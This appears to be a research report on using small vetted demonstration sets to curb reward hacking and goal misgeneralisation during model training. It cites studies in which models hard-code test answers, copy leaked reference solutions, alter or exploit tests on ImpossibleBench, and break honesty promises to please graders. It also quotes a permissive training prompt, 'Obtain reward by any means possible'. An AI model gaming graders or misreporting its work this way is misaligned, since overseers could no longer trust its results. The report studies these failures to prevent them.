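# Using a small set of vetted demonstrations to steer how a model follows instructions on new tasks

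## What an anchor set is and what problem it addresses

An anchor set is a small collection of demonstrations, each checked by people, that a developer adds to a language model's training to establish how the model interprets its instructions. Developers hope the model will then interpret instructions the same way on a much larger set of tasks that nobody has checked. This approach addresses a weakness of automatic grading, which can reward the wrong thing for a long time before anyone notices.

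In one coding task, a model is asked to write a function that returns the first element of each sublist in a list. The instruction comes with one test, which is the only test the grader runs. It checks that the function returns 1 and 3 when given a list of the sublists (1, 2) and (3). A function that picks out first elements passes, but so does one that ignores its input and always returns 1 and 3. (A researcher quotes this real task in the comments under *Inoculation prompting*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong.) Because both functions get the same grade, a model that receives enough grades of this kind can learn to satisfy tests, which is not quite the same as learning to write working functions.

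A model can learn the wrong lesson in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer further trains an existing model to reproduce the responses in a set of demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with a full response or, for a model that works with tools, a full sequence of actions. If the demonstrated functions are hard-coded answers, the model learns to write hard-coded answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model has no response to copy. It attempts the task, usually many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour in the high-scoring attempts more likely. A hard-coded answer that scores well only has to appear occasionally for training to start strengthening it. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's author did not intend.

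The failure can be seen as a misreading of the instruction. "Make this function work" has an intended reading and at least one other, "do whatever scores well", that fits the same training data. When only an honest solution passes the tests, both readings lead to the same output, so the grades can't distinguish them. But if the tests also let a dishonest solution pass, the second reading earns higher grades.

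### Why better graders and sterner prompts fall short

Loopholes are common in RL environments. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes RL training on a mixture of agent tasks. In one early run, the models searched build folders, source copies and package caches for the reference solution instead of writing their own. In one coding environment, they recovered it in 12.33% of all attempts and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. The second figure matters more because RL strengthens behavior that earns reward, including these shortcuts.

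The team removed the leaks it had identified and protected the test files. This obvious remedy is often a good one, but it fixes only one environment at a time, and only after someone has noticed the problem. In another environment in the same project, a language model grader was too lenient about invalid tool use, which contributed to repeated collapses in reward and required a separate fix.

Telling the model not to cheat is easier, but it helps less than one would hope, and the model can misread that instruction too. *BAITBENCH* (2026) measured how often seven agents took optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 took them most often, at a rate of 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 least often, at 20.8%. Half the runs included an instruction not to rely on strategies that would generalise badly. This lowered the overall rate by about six percentage points, from a base above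 50%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro took shortcuts 8.3 points more often with the instruction than without it. Anthropic has released newer models since, so these rates may not apply to its current ones.

In the same experiments, the rate of reward hacking differed widely between task families, which are groups of tasks with similar content, tools and grading, such as bug fixing or summarising medical notes. On a classification task with no signal to find, the judges flagged reward hacking in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 57.1% overall. A developer who inspected that family first would have underestimated the problem.

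### Inoculation prompting

The anchor-set proposal grew out of inoculation prompting, which leaves the faulty training data unchanged but asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so that the model shows it less when nobody asks for it. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add a line such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" to the coding prompts during training and remove it afterwards. They argue that a model that already cheats on request needs to change little to fit data full of cheating, so training has little effect on its default behaviour. Tan and colleagues (2025), in a second paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, describe a toy case in which every training response is in Spanish and in capitals. When the training prompts include the line "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English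 once the line is removed.

The technique reduced unwanted behaviour in all four fine-tuning settings that Wichers and colleagues tried, but the developer must know in advance which behaviour to name. A more important limitation here is that every example sits under the permissive prompt, so the model gets no examples of how to behave under an ordinary one, and the developer relies on it to default to acceptable behaviour. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues object in *Don't Inoculate Everything* that the method does not specify when the wanted and unwanted traits should appear, and they find that prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait can still bring it out.

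### The proposal of October 2025

In the comments under the LessWrong post, a researcher from Tan's team suggested filling the gap by training a model on malicious behaviour under malicious system prompts (the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation) and on benign behaviour under benign ones, so that it behaves maliciously only under malicious prompts. The researcher noted that someone would have to label the examples accurately enough to give each the right prompt, and another commenter replied with numbers.

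The proposal runs 10,000 examples under a prompt that permits gaming the grader and another 100 under a benign prompt. The commenter's permissive prompt begins "Obtain reward by any means possible" and explains that this will sometimes mean doing what the developer intended, but that the model should use an unintended strategy wherever one would score higher. Nobody audits the 10,000, and the working assumption is that RL will teach the model to cheat there whenever cheating scores higher. The 100 are checked very thoroughly to confirm that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, never tries to hack, and that some of the examples offered a chance to hack. Without such examples, a model bent on scoring well might have produced the same honest work.

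One reason to use a small vetted set is that people can audit 100 trajectories but can't realistically audit 10,000. A trajectory is the record of everything the model wrote and did in one attempt. Labelling also becomes easier, because the permissive prompt describes the large set correctly whether or not a given example contains a hack.

The rest is conjecture. The commenter argues that once RL has taught the model how to maximise reward, it should be "conceptually simple" for it to learn not to do so maliciously, even from a small number of examples. One possible reason is that the model has to tell the intended solution from the exploit to follow the permissive prompt. If it can already do that, the 100 examples need only teach it which of the two an ordinary prompt calls for, which is much less to learn than the distinction itself. The argument is reasonable, but the commenter offers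 no experiment to support it, and one of the inoculation researchers replied in the thread that general wording of this sort had worked less well for them than specific instructions.

The comment also doesn't specify whether the model should imitate the 100 trajectories or produce them itself during RL. The choice matters because imitation uses a fixed set of 100, which people can check once, while RL generates new attempts on every pass through the tasks, and someone would have to check those too.

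Another participant in the thread asked whether a model that was trained on inoculated coding data and followed coding instructions as intended would also do so on very different code, or on mathematics, knowledge retrieval or writing. The reply was that a developer need not rely on natural generalisation alone and could supply "a few vetted examples demonstrating how to generalize". The respondent added that in practice one would probably want to vet diverse examples from every kind of training task for safety, and that it would be interesting to see whether the effect transfers from one kind of task to another.

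The caveat is a significant concession, because if every kind of task needs its own vetted examples, the set has to grow with the number of kinds and will not cover those the developer did not foresee. The proposal is most attractive if the effect transfers from one kind of task to another, but its own defender was least willing to count on that.

### What researchers have tried since

There appears to be no published run of the full recipe, but several experiments cover parts of it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues probably come closest. They combine inoculation prompting with a small pool of safe examples, which show only the wanted trait, and add varied prompts to those examples. The pool made up 5% of the data, and they oversampled it so that the model trained on each safe example more often than on the others. The unwanted trait leaked less than under standard inoculation, and the model kept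 more of the wanted trait. In the commenter's scheme, 5% would be about 500 examples, five times the number proposed. A *research note on selective inoculation* looks at a similar split, in which only the examples that show the bad trait get the inoculation prompt.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) instead starts from the demonstrations. It uses a task from *Countdown-Code* (2026), an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can also earn its reward by editing the file that holds the test. The researchers trained a model on this gameable reward together with a second, learned reward for behaving like the demonstrations. The model was nearly as accurate as one trained with a perfect grader, and hacking stayed minimal. This gives some support to the view that demonstrations can limit the hacking of a faulty reward, but less to the need for careful vetting, because OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations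 and a tenth of them contained hacks. The experiment used only one type of puzzle with one known loophole, so it did not test whether good conduct would spread to other tasks.

Two further methods separate training from deployment by prompt, as the commenter does, but use no vetted examples. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) trains a model with RL under a task-specific prompt, while a penalty keeps its responses under the default prompt close to those of the original model. Hacking on coding tasks fell to almost zero under all four prompts tested, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. Because the original model serves as the anchor, the method can only be as good as that model's behavior.

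Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, write a description of the grader into each training prompt and then name a better grader at deployment. They trained a model only on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant, then asked for the standard "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. The model had scored 82.0% on even-handedness before this training. Afterwards it scored 64.8%, against 49.8% for a model trained on the same answers without labels, so the label recovered a little under half of the drop. In their second experiment, where the reward favoured agreeing with users' wrong sums, the model came to follow the label in six of nine training runs. These results suggest that a description in words can move a model some way towards a standard that no training example displayed, but not reliably. An anchor set uses a few well-chosen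 examples in the hope that they will move the model further.

### The running example

"Anchor set" is this report's term for the 100 examples described only as "vetted" in the LessWrong thread. In vetting, a person closely checks that a demonstration does what the instruction intended, including in cases where a shortcut was available. The term excludes the permissive prompt on the other 10,000 examples, since a developer could adopt either half of the proposal without the other.

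Suppose a developer is about to train a model by RL on 10,000 tasks, in 20 families of 500, such as bug fixing and summarising medical notes. Each family has its own automatic grader, and the developer suspects that several graders have loopholes but doesn't know which. The developer has the time and money to vet 100 demonstrations. They could vet five for each family, or 20 for each of five families, which would leave the other 15 families (7,500 tasks) with none.

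If the model hacked at the overall rate from the early *Maco-RL* run, one attempt at each task in a single family would produce about 62 hacks, and just five vetted demonstrations would have to outweigh them.

The developer makes several decisions, roughly in this order. The first is which examples to use, since the intended reading and its rivals conflict on only some tasks. The second is how many to use, and research on teaching a model a format or a skill may give a different answer from research on changing its conduct. The developer then has to divide the examples among the 20 families, organise and pay for the vetting, and decide whether to attach written reasons to each demonstration. For training, the developer decides how to combine the 100 demonstrations with fine-tuning or RL on the rest. Finally, the developer tests the model on task families deliberately kept out of the anchor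 set, to see whether it applies the intended reading there too.

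## Choosing examples that separate the intended reading from its rivals

A demonstration can pass every check without helping to establish how the model interprets its instructions. For example, if only a correct bug fix can pass the tests, "do what was asked" and "please the grader" lead to the same code, so the demonstration gives no evidence about which one the developer meant.

This is underspecification, a term that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) brought into machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A network can learn many patterns that explain its training data equally well, and the developer may have to add information to determine which one it learns. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to prompts that omit essential requirements and so allow several valid but inconsistent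 behaviours. In its tests, models reliably met 41.1% of the omitted requirements, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as a warning about the weather in travel advice. "Ignore the test if it contradicts the request" also applies only in particular circumstances, so a developer probably shouldn't count on the model to infer it.

### A worked calculation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how much each demonstration is worth. It starts from the prior odds between two readings and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each demonstration: the probability of the demonstrated behaviour under one reading, divided by its probability under the other. Suppose that earlier training has left odds of 50 to 1 in favour of "please the grader" over "do what was asked". (All the figures in this calculation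 are invented.)

For the bug fix with complete tests, the likelihood ratio is 1, so even a hundred such demonstrations leave the odds at 50 to 1.

Now suppose one of the tests contradicts the written request, and the demonstration follows the request and fails the test. A model with the intended reading would do this with probability 0.9, say, and a model that optimizes for the grader with probability 0.1, a ratio of 9. One such demonstration cuts the odds to 50 to 9, still in favour of the grader reading. A second makes them 81 to 50 in favour of the intended reading, and a third makes them 729 to 50, or about 15 to 1.

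Three demonstrations have separated the intended reading from its rivals where a hundred could not, which explains why the October 2025 proposal wanted some of its vetted examples to offer a chance to hack. If only a tenth of the tasks offer that chance, 100 examples drawn at random will include about ten that separate the readings, and the developer will also pay to vet the other 90. This calculation assumes that each demonstration adds new evidence, but three versions of the same faulty test with different variable names provide little more evidence than one.

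The developer also has to guess the model's prior, which can heavily favour one reading over another. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on prompts whose demonstrations had two features that predicted the labels equally well. The models strongly favoured some features, for instance sentiment over punctuation, and adding instructions or using more meaningful labels did not easily override the strongest preferences.

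### A reading that coding examples cannot rule out

No number of coding examples can shift the odds between the intended reading and the rival "do what was asked in coding, please the grader elsewhere", because both lead to the same behaviour on every coding task. Three good examples seem like plenty only when this third reading is left out and there are just two to compare.

If the third reading has the same prior weight as the intended one, the weights are 50, 1 and 1. Three separating examples, all from coding, reduce the weight on "please the grader" to 0.05 and leave the other two at 0.729 each, so the intended reading has a probability of about 48%. Adding one separating example from medical notes, with the same likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, raises it to about 89%. The examples still fit "do what was asked in coding and medical notes, please the grader elsewhere". A developer can't include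 an example from every family, so the set eventually has to rely on the model favouring the simpler reading.

Experiments on grammar suggest that evidence separating two rules helps mainly in the setting where it appears. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text with many sentences showing that a verb agrees with its subject rather than the nearest noun. They then continued training on English text that fit either rule. The earlier evidence raised accuracy on English agreement by 5.45 percentage points when the first text was English, 1.68 points when it was German, and 0.53 points when it was Japanese. Even when both texts were English, the gain fell to 0.79 points if the researchers gave them separate vocabularies. These models were tiny by current standards, and most of the network was frozen in the second stage,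 so the sizes of the gains may not carry over to a large model.

*Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) reports something similar in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had to write a database query for each possible meaning of an ambiguous question. After fine-tuning on one data set, the model covered the meanings in that set very well but failed to generalise to another.

### What the calculation leaves out

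Gradient descent, which trains a network through many small adjustments to its weights, can produce different results from the same data, whereas a Bayesian who starts from the same prior and sees the same data always ends with the same odds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to turn statements into questions, using question examples that fitted both a rule based on sentence structure and a rule based on word order. Other sentences in the data favoured one rule or the other. The researchers ran each mixture 80 times, changing only the random seed. When 10% of those other sentences favoured structure, some runs scored 0% on a test that separates the rules and others scored between 80% and 100%. Some runs learned the word-order rule even when all of those other sentences favoured structure. A developer who trains once with an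 anchor set and gets good behaviour may therefore have been lucky with the seed.

An earlier study of the same task, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), found that more complex sentences pushed models towards the structural rule, while a wider variety of sentences made them more likely to follow any rule at all instead of memorising patterns. The calculation does not account for either effect.

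The odds calculation also uses only the number of separating examples. Three of them multiply the odds by 729 whether there are a hundred other examples or ten thousand. In actual training, their share of the data matters, and the best evidence on this comes from video games.

### How common the separating cases have to be

Researchers first studied this question as goal misgeneralisation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as a model drawing the wrong general lesson from its training. Unlike reward hacking, it can happen even when the reward is correct throughout training.

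Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for touching a coin. The 100,000 generated training levels were varied, but the coin was always at the far right end, so no level distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level.

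They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing so in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results, and higher shares helped further. To interpret the results, they also worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident, and found that this would happen often. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%.

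The separating cases don't always have to cover the whole range. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A limited range worked less well when Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese placed in a region around one corner of a maze. The mouse kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not separated colour from shape, and the developers would have needed to think of that distinction beforehand to include a case for it.

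Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal ("go to the corner") is also optimal for the true goal ("go to the cheese"). In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that is optimal for the proxy loses at most α in average reward. Training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it stops within ε of it and α is no larger than ε, the wrong policy can count as good enough.

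In those experiments, ordinary training on randomly drawn levels needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of the total in two grid-world games and about 1% in a third. In the running example, 100 separating demonstrations added to 10,000 tasks would make up just under 1%. The comparison is loose. A language model may need a smaller share than the mouse did because it already has some grasp of what people mean by their requests. But it may need a larger share because some of the developer's 10,000 tasks will actively reward the wrong goal, while the mouse's ordinary levels were neutral between the two goals.

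Abdel Sadek and colleagues needed fewer distinguishing levels because they chose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so the method keeps replaying those levels. In one game, every version of the method worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The method failed when distinguishing levels were too rare to find, and in the most complex game one version did worse than choosing levels at random because its estimate of the best possible reward was wrong.

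A developer could apply the idea to an anchor set by repeating the demonstrations that the model currently gets most wrong. The developer can't use the whole method, because it assumes a reliable reward on distinguishing levels, and the developer's graders are least reliable in those cases. A person therefore has to supply the right answer.

### Separating readings in a language model

The closest test of separating examples in language models comes from *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022). The paper used prompts made of labelled sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", where the label might depend on the animal or on the outdoor location, and later sentences in the prompt showed which. A GPT-3 model fine-tuned on 272 of these prompts from four tasks became much better at identifying the relevant feature in two tasks it had not seen. Fine-tuning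 on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. This is good support for choosing ambiguous cases and resolving them, but the model learned to use evidence in the prompt, and an anchor set has to work when the prompt contains no such evidence.

Demonstrations can also move a model from one wrong reading to another. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a Russian question meant to ask how long crows incubate their eggs. With no demonstrations, the model gave the number of eggs. With one unrelated demonstration, about the year of Pushkin's birth, it gave the breeding season. With two, it answered the intended question.

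A more serious difficulty is that a model trying to please the grader can change its behavior to match what it has been told the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training, and fine-tuned them on invented documents about what graders reward. A late copy broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%.

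The researchers warn that adding cases where honesty and a high score diverge may not fix a model that aims for the score. If the model correctly predicts that a particular grader rewards honesty, it will be honest and score well, so its behavior is equally likely under either goal (a likelihood ratio of 1). A separating case therefore needs a grader that would visibly have rewarded the shortcut, and a demonstration that forgoes that reward. Even then, the whole set fits the reading "please whoever chose these demonstrations." No choice of cases can rule that reading out, because the developer includes only cases they approve of.

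### Writing the cases

The developer can start by listing the rival readings. Models don't help much with this by default, because they tend to pick one interpretation without saying so. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained models to list the possible interpretations with an answer for each. They tested this on question answering and database queries, so a person would need to extend the list for agent tasks. Past incidents of reward hacking are another source of rival readings.

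Next, the developer pairs the intended reading with each rival and writes a case on which the two lead to different behaviour. A table makes the gaps easy to see:

| Case | Do what was asked | Please the grader | As asked in coding only | Follow the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix with complete tests | Correct fix | Correct fix | Correct fix | Correct fix |
| Bug fix where one test contradicts the request | Correct fix, reports the test | Special code for that test | Correct fix, reports the test | Correct fix |
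| Medical summary where the grader counts key terms | Short, accurate summary | Summary padded with key terms | Summary padded with key terms | Short, accurate summary |
| "List the medications in this note", where the note mentions a drug the patient's mother takes | Leaves out the mother's drug | Depends on the grader | Depends on the grader | Includes the mother's drug |

The first row doesn't separate the intended reading from any rival. In the second and third, a shortcut is available and the demonstration doesn't use it. In the fourth, the literal request differs from the intended one. This is a separate problem, because a model whose behavior doesn't depend on its grade can still follow an instruction too literally.

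The demonstration set can create rival readings that are easy to overlook. If every demonstration with a suspicious test ends in a complaint about the test, the model may learn to complain about tests. Some demonstrations should therefore include an odd-looking test that is correct, or a user who does want a hard-coded value.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides a ready method for coding cases. The researchers had a language model alter existing tests to contradict the written task, either by changing one expected value or by adding a second test that conflicts with the first. For tasks from real software projects, they then ran the altered tests on the original correct solution and on an empty one. Both should fail, so they discarded the altered tests that either solution passed, which were 8.8% of the single-value changes and 3.4% of the conflicting tests.

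Their results also matter for how to word the instruction. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks with conflicting tests when told simply to implement the function according to its specification and leave the tests alone. When they were told to stop and report any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. An honest demonstration under the stricter wording is weak evidence for the intended reading, because a model that usually cheats would often be honest under that wording too. The anchor set should mostly use the plain wording that people use in practice.

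Before paying anyone to vet a case, the developer can run the current model on it 20 times. If the model does the right thing in 19 runs, a demonstration of that case can improve its behavior very little. If it does so in only two, its success rate is roughly the 0.1 used in the calculation, and the case is worth vetting.

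## How few examples can teach a format or a skill

The developer in the running example can vet 100 demonstrations and needs to know whether that is close to enough. Optimism usually rests on research on data efficiency, in which language models have learned to hold a conversation or solve competition mathematics from a thousand examples, or even from one. Most of this research measures whether a model can produce a certain kind of answer. A model that games its graders can usually produce the honest answer already, so an anchor set has to change which answer it gives.

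### Conversation from a thousand examples

An early result on conduct came in 2021, when Irene Solaiman and Christy Dennison of OpenAI described PALMS, a process in which they wrote 80 short question-and-answer texts reflecting a stated set of values and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Human raters judged the model's answers closer to those values after fine-tuning, and the effect was larger in bigger models. Such a small number of examples is encouraging for an anchor set, but nobody had previously rewarded GPT-3 for departing from those values.

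*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model, which had only learned to continue text, on 1,000 prompt-response pairs. Of these, 750 came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction. The team wrote another 200 and took 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the responses kept to the style of a helpful assistant.

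Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They rated its response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and DaVinci003's in 65%. OpenAI had trained DaVinci003 with RL on human feedback. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 machine-written examples.

To explain this, Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, the initial training on a huge body of text, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. One of their smaller experiments fits this well. The 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and in test conversations LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the team retrained it with 30 added dialogues, it failed on one of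 46. Thirty dialogues contain very little knowledge, so they probably helped the model use an ability it already had.

But preference votes don't show what the raters were responding to. A well-organised answer can win despite containing an error, and the team had selected and edited the training responses for style. GPT-4 gave similar verdicts as a judge and agreed with the crowd workers 78% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, but a shared preference for style could also explain that. The finding that more data brought no improvement relies entirely on ChatGPT's grades. It rated the helpfulness of smaller, 7-billion-parameter models on a six-point scale, and their scores levelled off even as the training set grew 16-fold. This is a serious weakness for an anchor set, because a report of honest work and a convincing imitation of one could get the same grade.

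LIMA's safety results are the most relevant to conduct and the least impressive. Its training set included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, each paired with a partial or full refusal. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model responded safely to 80%, but to only six of the ten that had malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, it suggested an antihistamine and explained how to give it. An anchor set has to work in implicit cases because a task description doesn't normally mention loopholes in the grader.

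Later researchers automated the selection of examples. In DEITA (2024), Liu and colleagues scored examples for complexity and quality, then chose a varied set of 6,000. Models trained on these did about as well as open models trained on more than ten times as many.

### Mathematics from a thousand solutions

A small set of examples can improve mathematical reasoning, which seemed likely to need far more data than conversation. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with detailed solutions. Its score rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

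Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained the same model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. Its AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or to 56.7% when they also controlled how long the model reasoned. The AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The two teams' scores for the model before training differ by about three problems. The gains are too large to be noise, but small differences between methods on this test mean little.

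Both teams chose their examples from much larger pools. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and removed those that existing models found easy. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,029 examples and selected for quality, difficulty and variety. A random 1,000 from that pool gave an AIME score of 36.7%, compared with 50.0% for the selected 1,000 and 53.3% for the whole pool. Most of the work behind such a result is in assembling and filtering the pool, so a developer who counts only the 1,000 examples will underestimate the effort.

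A grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the *s1* set to be correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach how to reason, and a solution can demonstrate careful checking and still end in the wrong answer. The number of wrong solutions is good evidence that the examples brought out a way of working rather than supplying mathematical facts. However, keeping wrong solutions is a poor precedent for an anchor set, where a demonstration that reasons carefully and then takes the shortcut would teach the rival reading.

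### Reinforcement learning on one problem

The most extreme result comes from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 74.0%, almost the same as the 75.2% it reached when trained on 1,209 problems.

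"One example" is a little misleading, because the model attempted the sail problem 1,024 times at every training step. Before step 100 it was already solving the problem almost every time, yet its scores on other problems kept improving for more than a thousand steps after that. By the end, its reasoning on the sail problem had become multilingual gibberish with a correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to other problems remained readable.

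The sail problem can't have taught the model much mathematics. Before any training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of its attempts, which is more accurate than the official answer of 12.8. When the researchers removed the reward and kept only a training term that encourages varied output, the MATH500 score still rose to 63.4%. They attribute some of the gain from RL to better answer formatting, although training on the sail problem brought a clear improvement beyond that.

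### How much information a skill needs

The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis was so vague that its supporters and critics argued about different things. Supporters pointed to models that learned from few examples, with few changed parameters, or from a prompt alone. Critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, replied that performance on many tasks keeps rising with more training data.

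Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made the claim precise. They define the complexity of a task T at a performance level δ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that scores at least δ. If the program P can also use a model with weights θ, the definition becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }.

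Under the hypothesis, many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but only a short one when a model is available. The program might contain a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a set of changes to the weights, so the definition measures all three kinds of evidence on the same scale. Because nobody can compute the true minimum length, the researchers searched for short programs, each of which gives an upper limit on it.

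On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems, a program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 model's score from below 30% to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that. A smaller model, SmolLM3, levelled off on the same test only when the program reached about six gigabytes. A model can therefore gain much of a skill from very little information and still need a great deal more to reach its best performance.

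This suggests that 100 demonstrations contain enough information. LIMA's 1,000 examples totaled about 750,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 100 of similar length would total about 75,000. Even if each token carried only one bit, they would hold about 17 times as much information as the 4,358-bit program. In principle, one bit is enough to choose between two readings.

The definition requires only that a short program exists, so it doesn't guarantee that ordinary training on a particular 100 examples will have the same effect. A prompt also counts as a short program, but telling models not to take shortcuts had only a small effect in the *BAITBENCH* experiments. A developer needs an intervention that works on a model with a particular training history, and the size of the shortest program can't guarantee that.

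### When the full data are already good

The results that most favor small sets often come from comparisons with weak data. Ye and colleagues compared their 817 solutions with 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, but training on those examples lowered the same model's AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%, so almost any good set would have done better. In *s1*, the larger pool was of better quality, and the thousand examples selected from it only roughly matched its performance.

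*RAISE* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests this more directly. Its method selects examples throughout training by how much each is expected to improve the final model. On Alpaca, it beat training on the full data while using only 1% as many training steps. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 55.5% on three benchmarks with this method, compared with 54.3% after full training and 52.7% before training.

The researchers then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu 3, a higher-quality collection. Training on the full collection raised the average over four benchmarks from 57.1% to 61.5%. No method limited to 1% of the data matched that. RAISE came closest with 59.7%, about three-fifths of the gain, and DEITA's selection method reached 58.0%. With 5% of the data, RAISE and one other method slightly exceeded full training. The researchers estimate that RAISE needs about 1.9 times as much computation as training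 on everything.

Most of the shortfall at 1% came from GSM8K, where RAISE scored 48.6% and full training 54.7%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, RAISE did slightly better than full training. These results fit the idea that a model needs few examples to use what it knows and more to become good at multi-step arithmetic.

The faults in the developer's 10,000 tasks differ in kind from those in Alpaca, though having known faults may make the tasks seem closer to Alpaca than to Tulu 3. Alpaca's poor answers are bad in many unrelated ways, and a small clean set can do better by leaving them out. The developer plans to keep training on its tasks, where a loophole in a grader rewards the same wrong behaviour every time the model exploits it.

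### How much depends on the starting model

The same examples can have very different effects on different models. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on their 817 solutions. This older model has the same number of parameters but had less mathematics and code in its pretraining, and it scored only 10.0% on the AIME. Training on the sail problem alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average over six mathematics benchmarks from 22.4% to 40.2%, but raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average from 17.5% to just 19.0%. Training the Llama model on 1,209 problems raised its average only to 19.8%.

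Qwen models improve on mathematics tests so readily that researchers dispute the cause. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little under random rewards or got worse. Random rewards don't indicate which answers are right, so the improvement must have come from something the Qwen model already had.

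Qwen2.5 models may already have seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that results for Qwen2.5 on such benchmarks may be unreliable, and offers a generator of new arithmetic problems as a cleaner test. This affects much of the evidence on learning from few examples, because *LIMO*, *s1* and the main one-problem experiment all used Qwen2.5 models.

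Memorised test questions can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They compared saved versions of OLMo models with the same architecture and size, taken from different points in training. Two versions that both began at 3.5% on the arithmetic test reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs under the same RL with correct rewards, so a developer could not have distinguished them by starting score alone.

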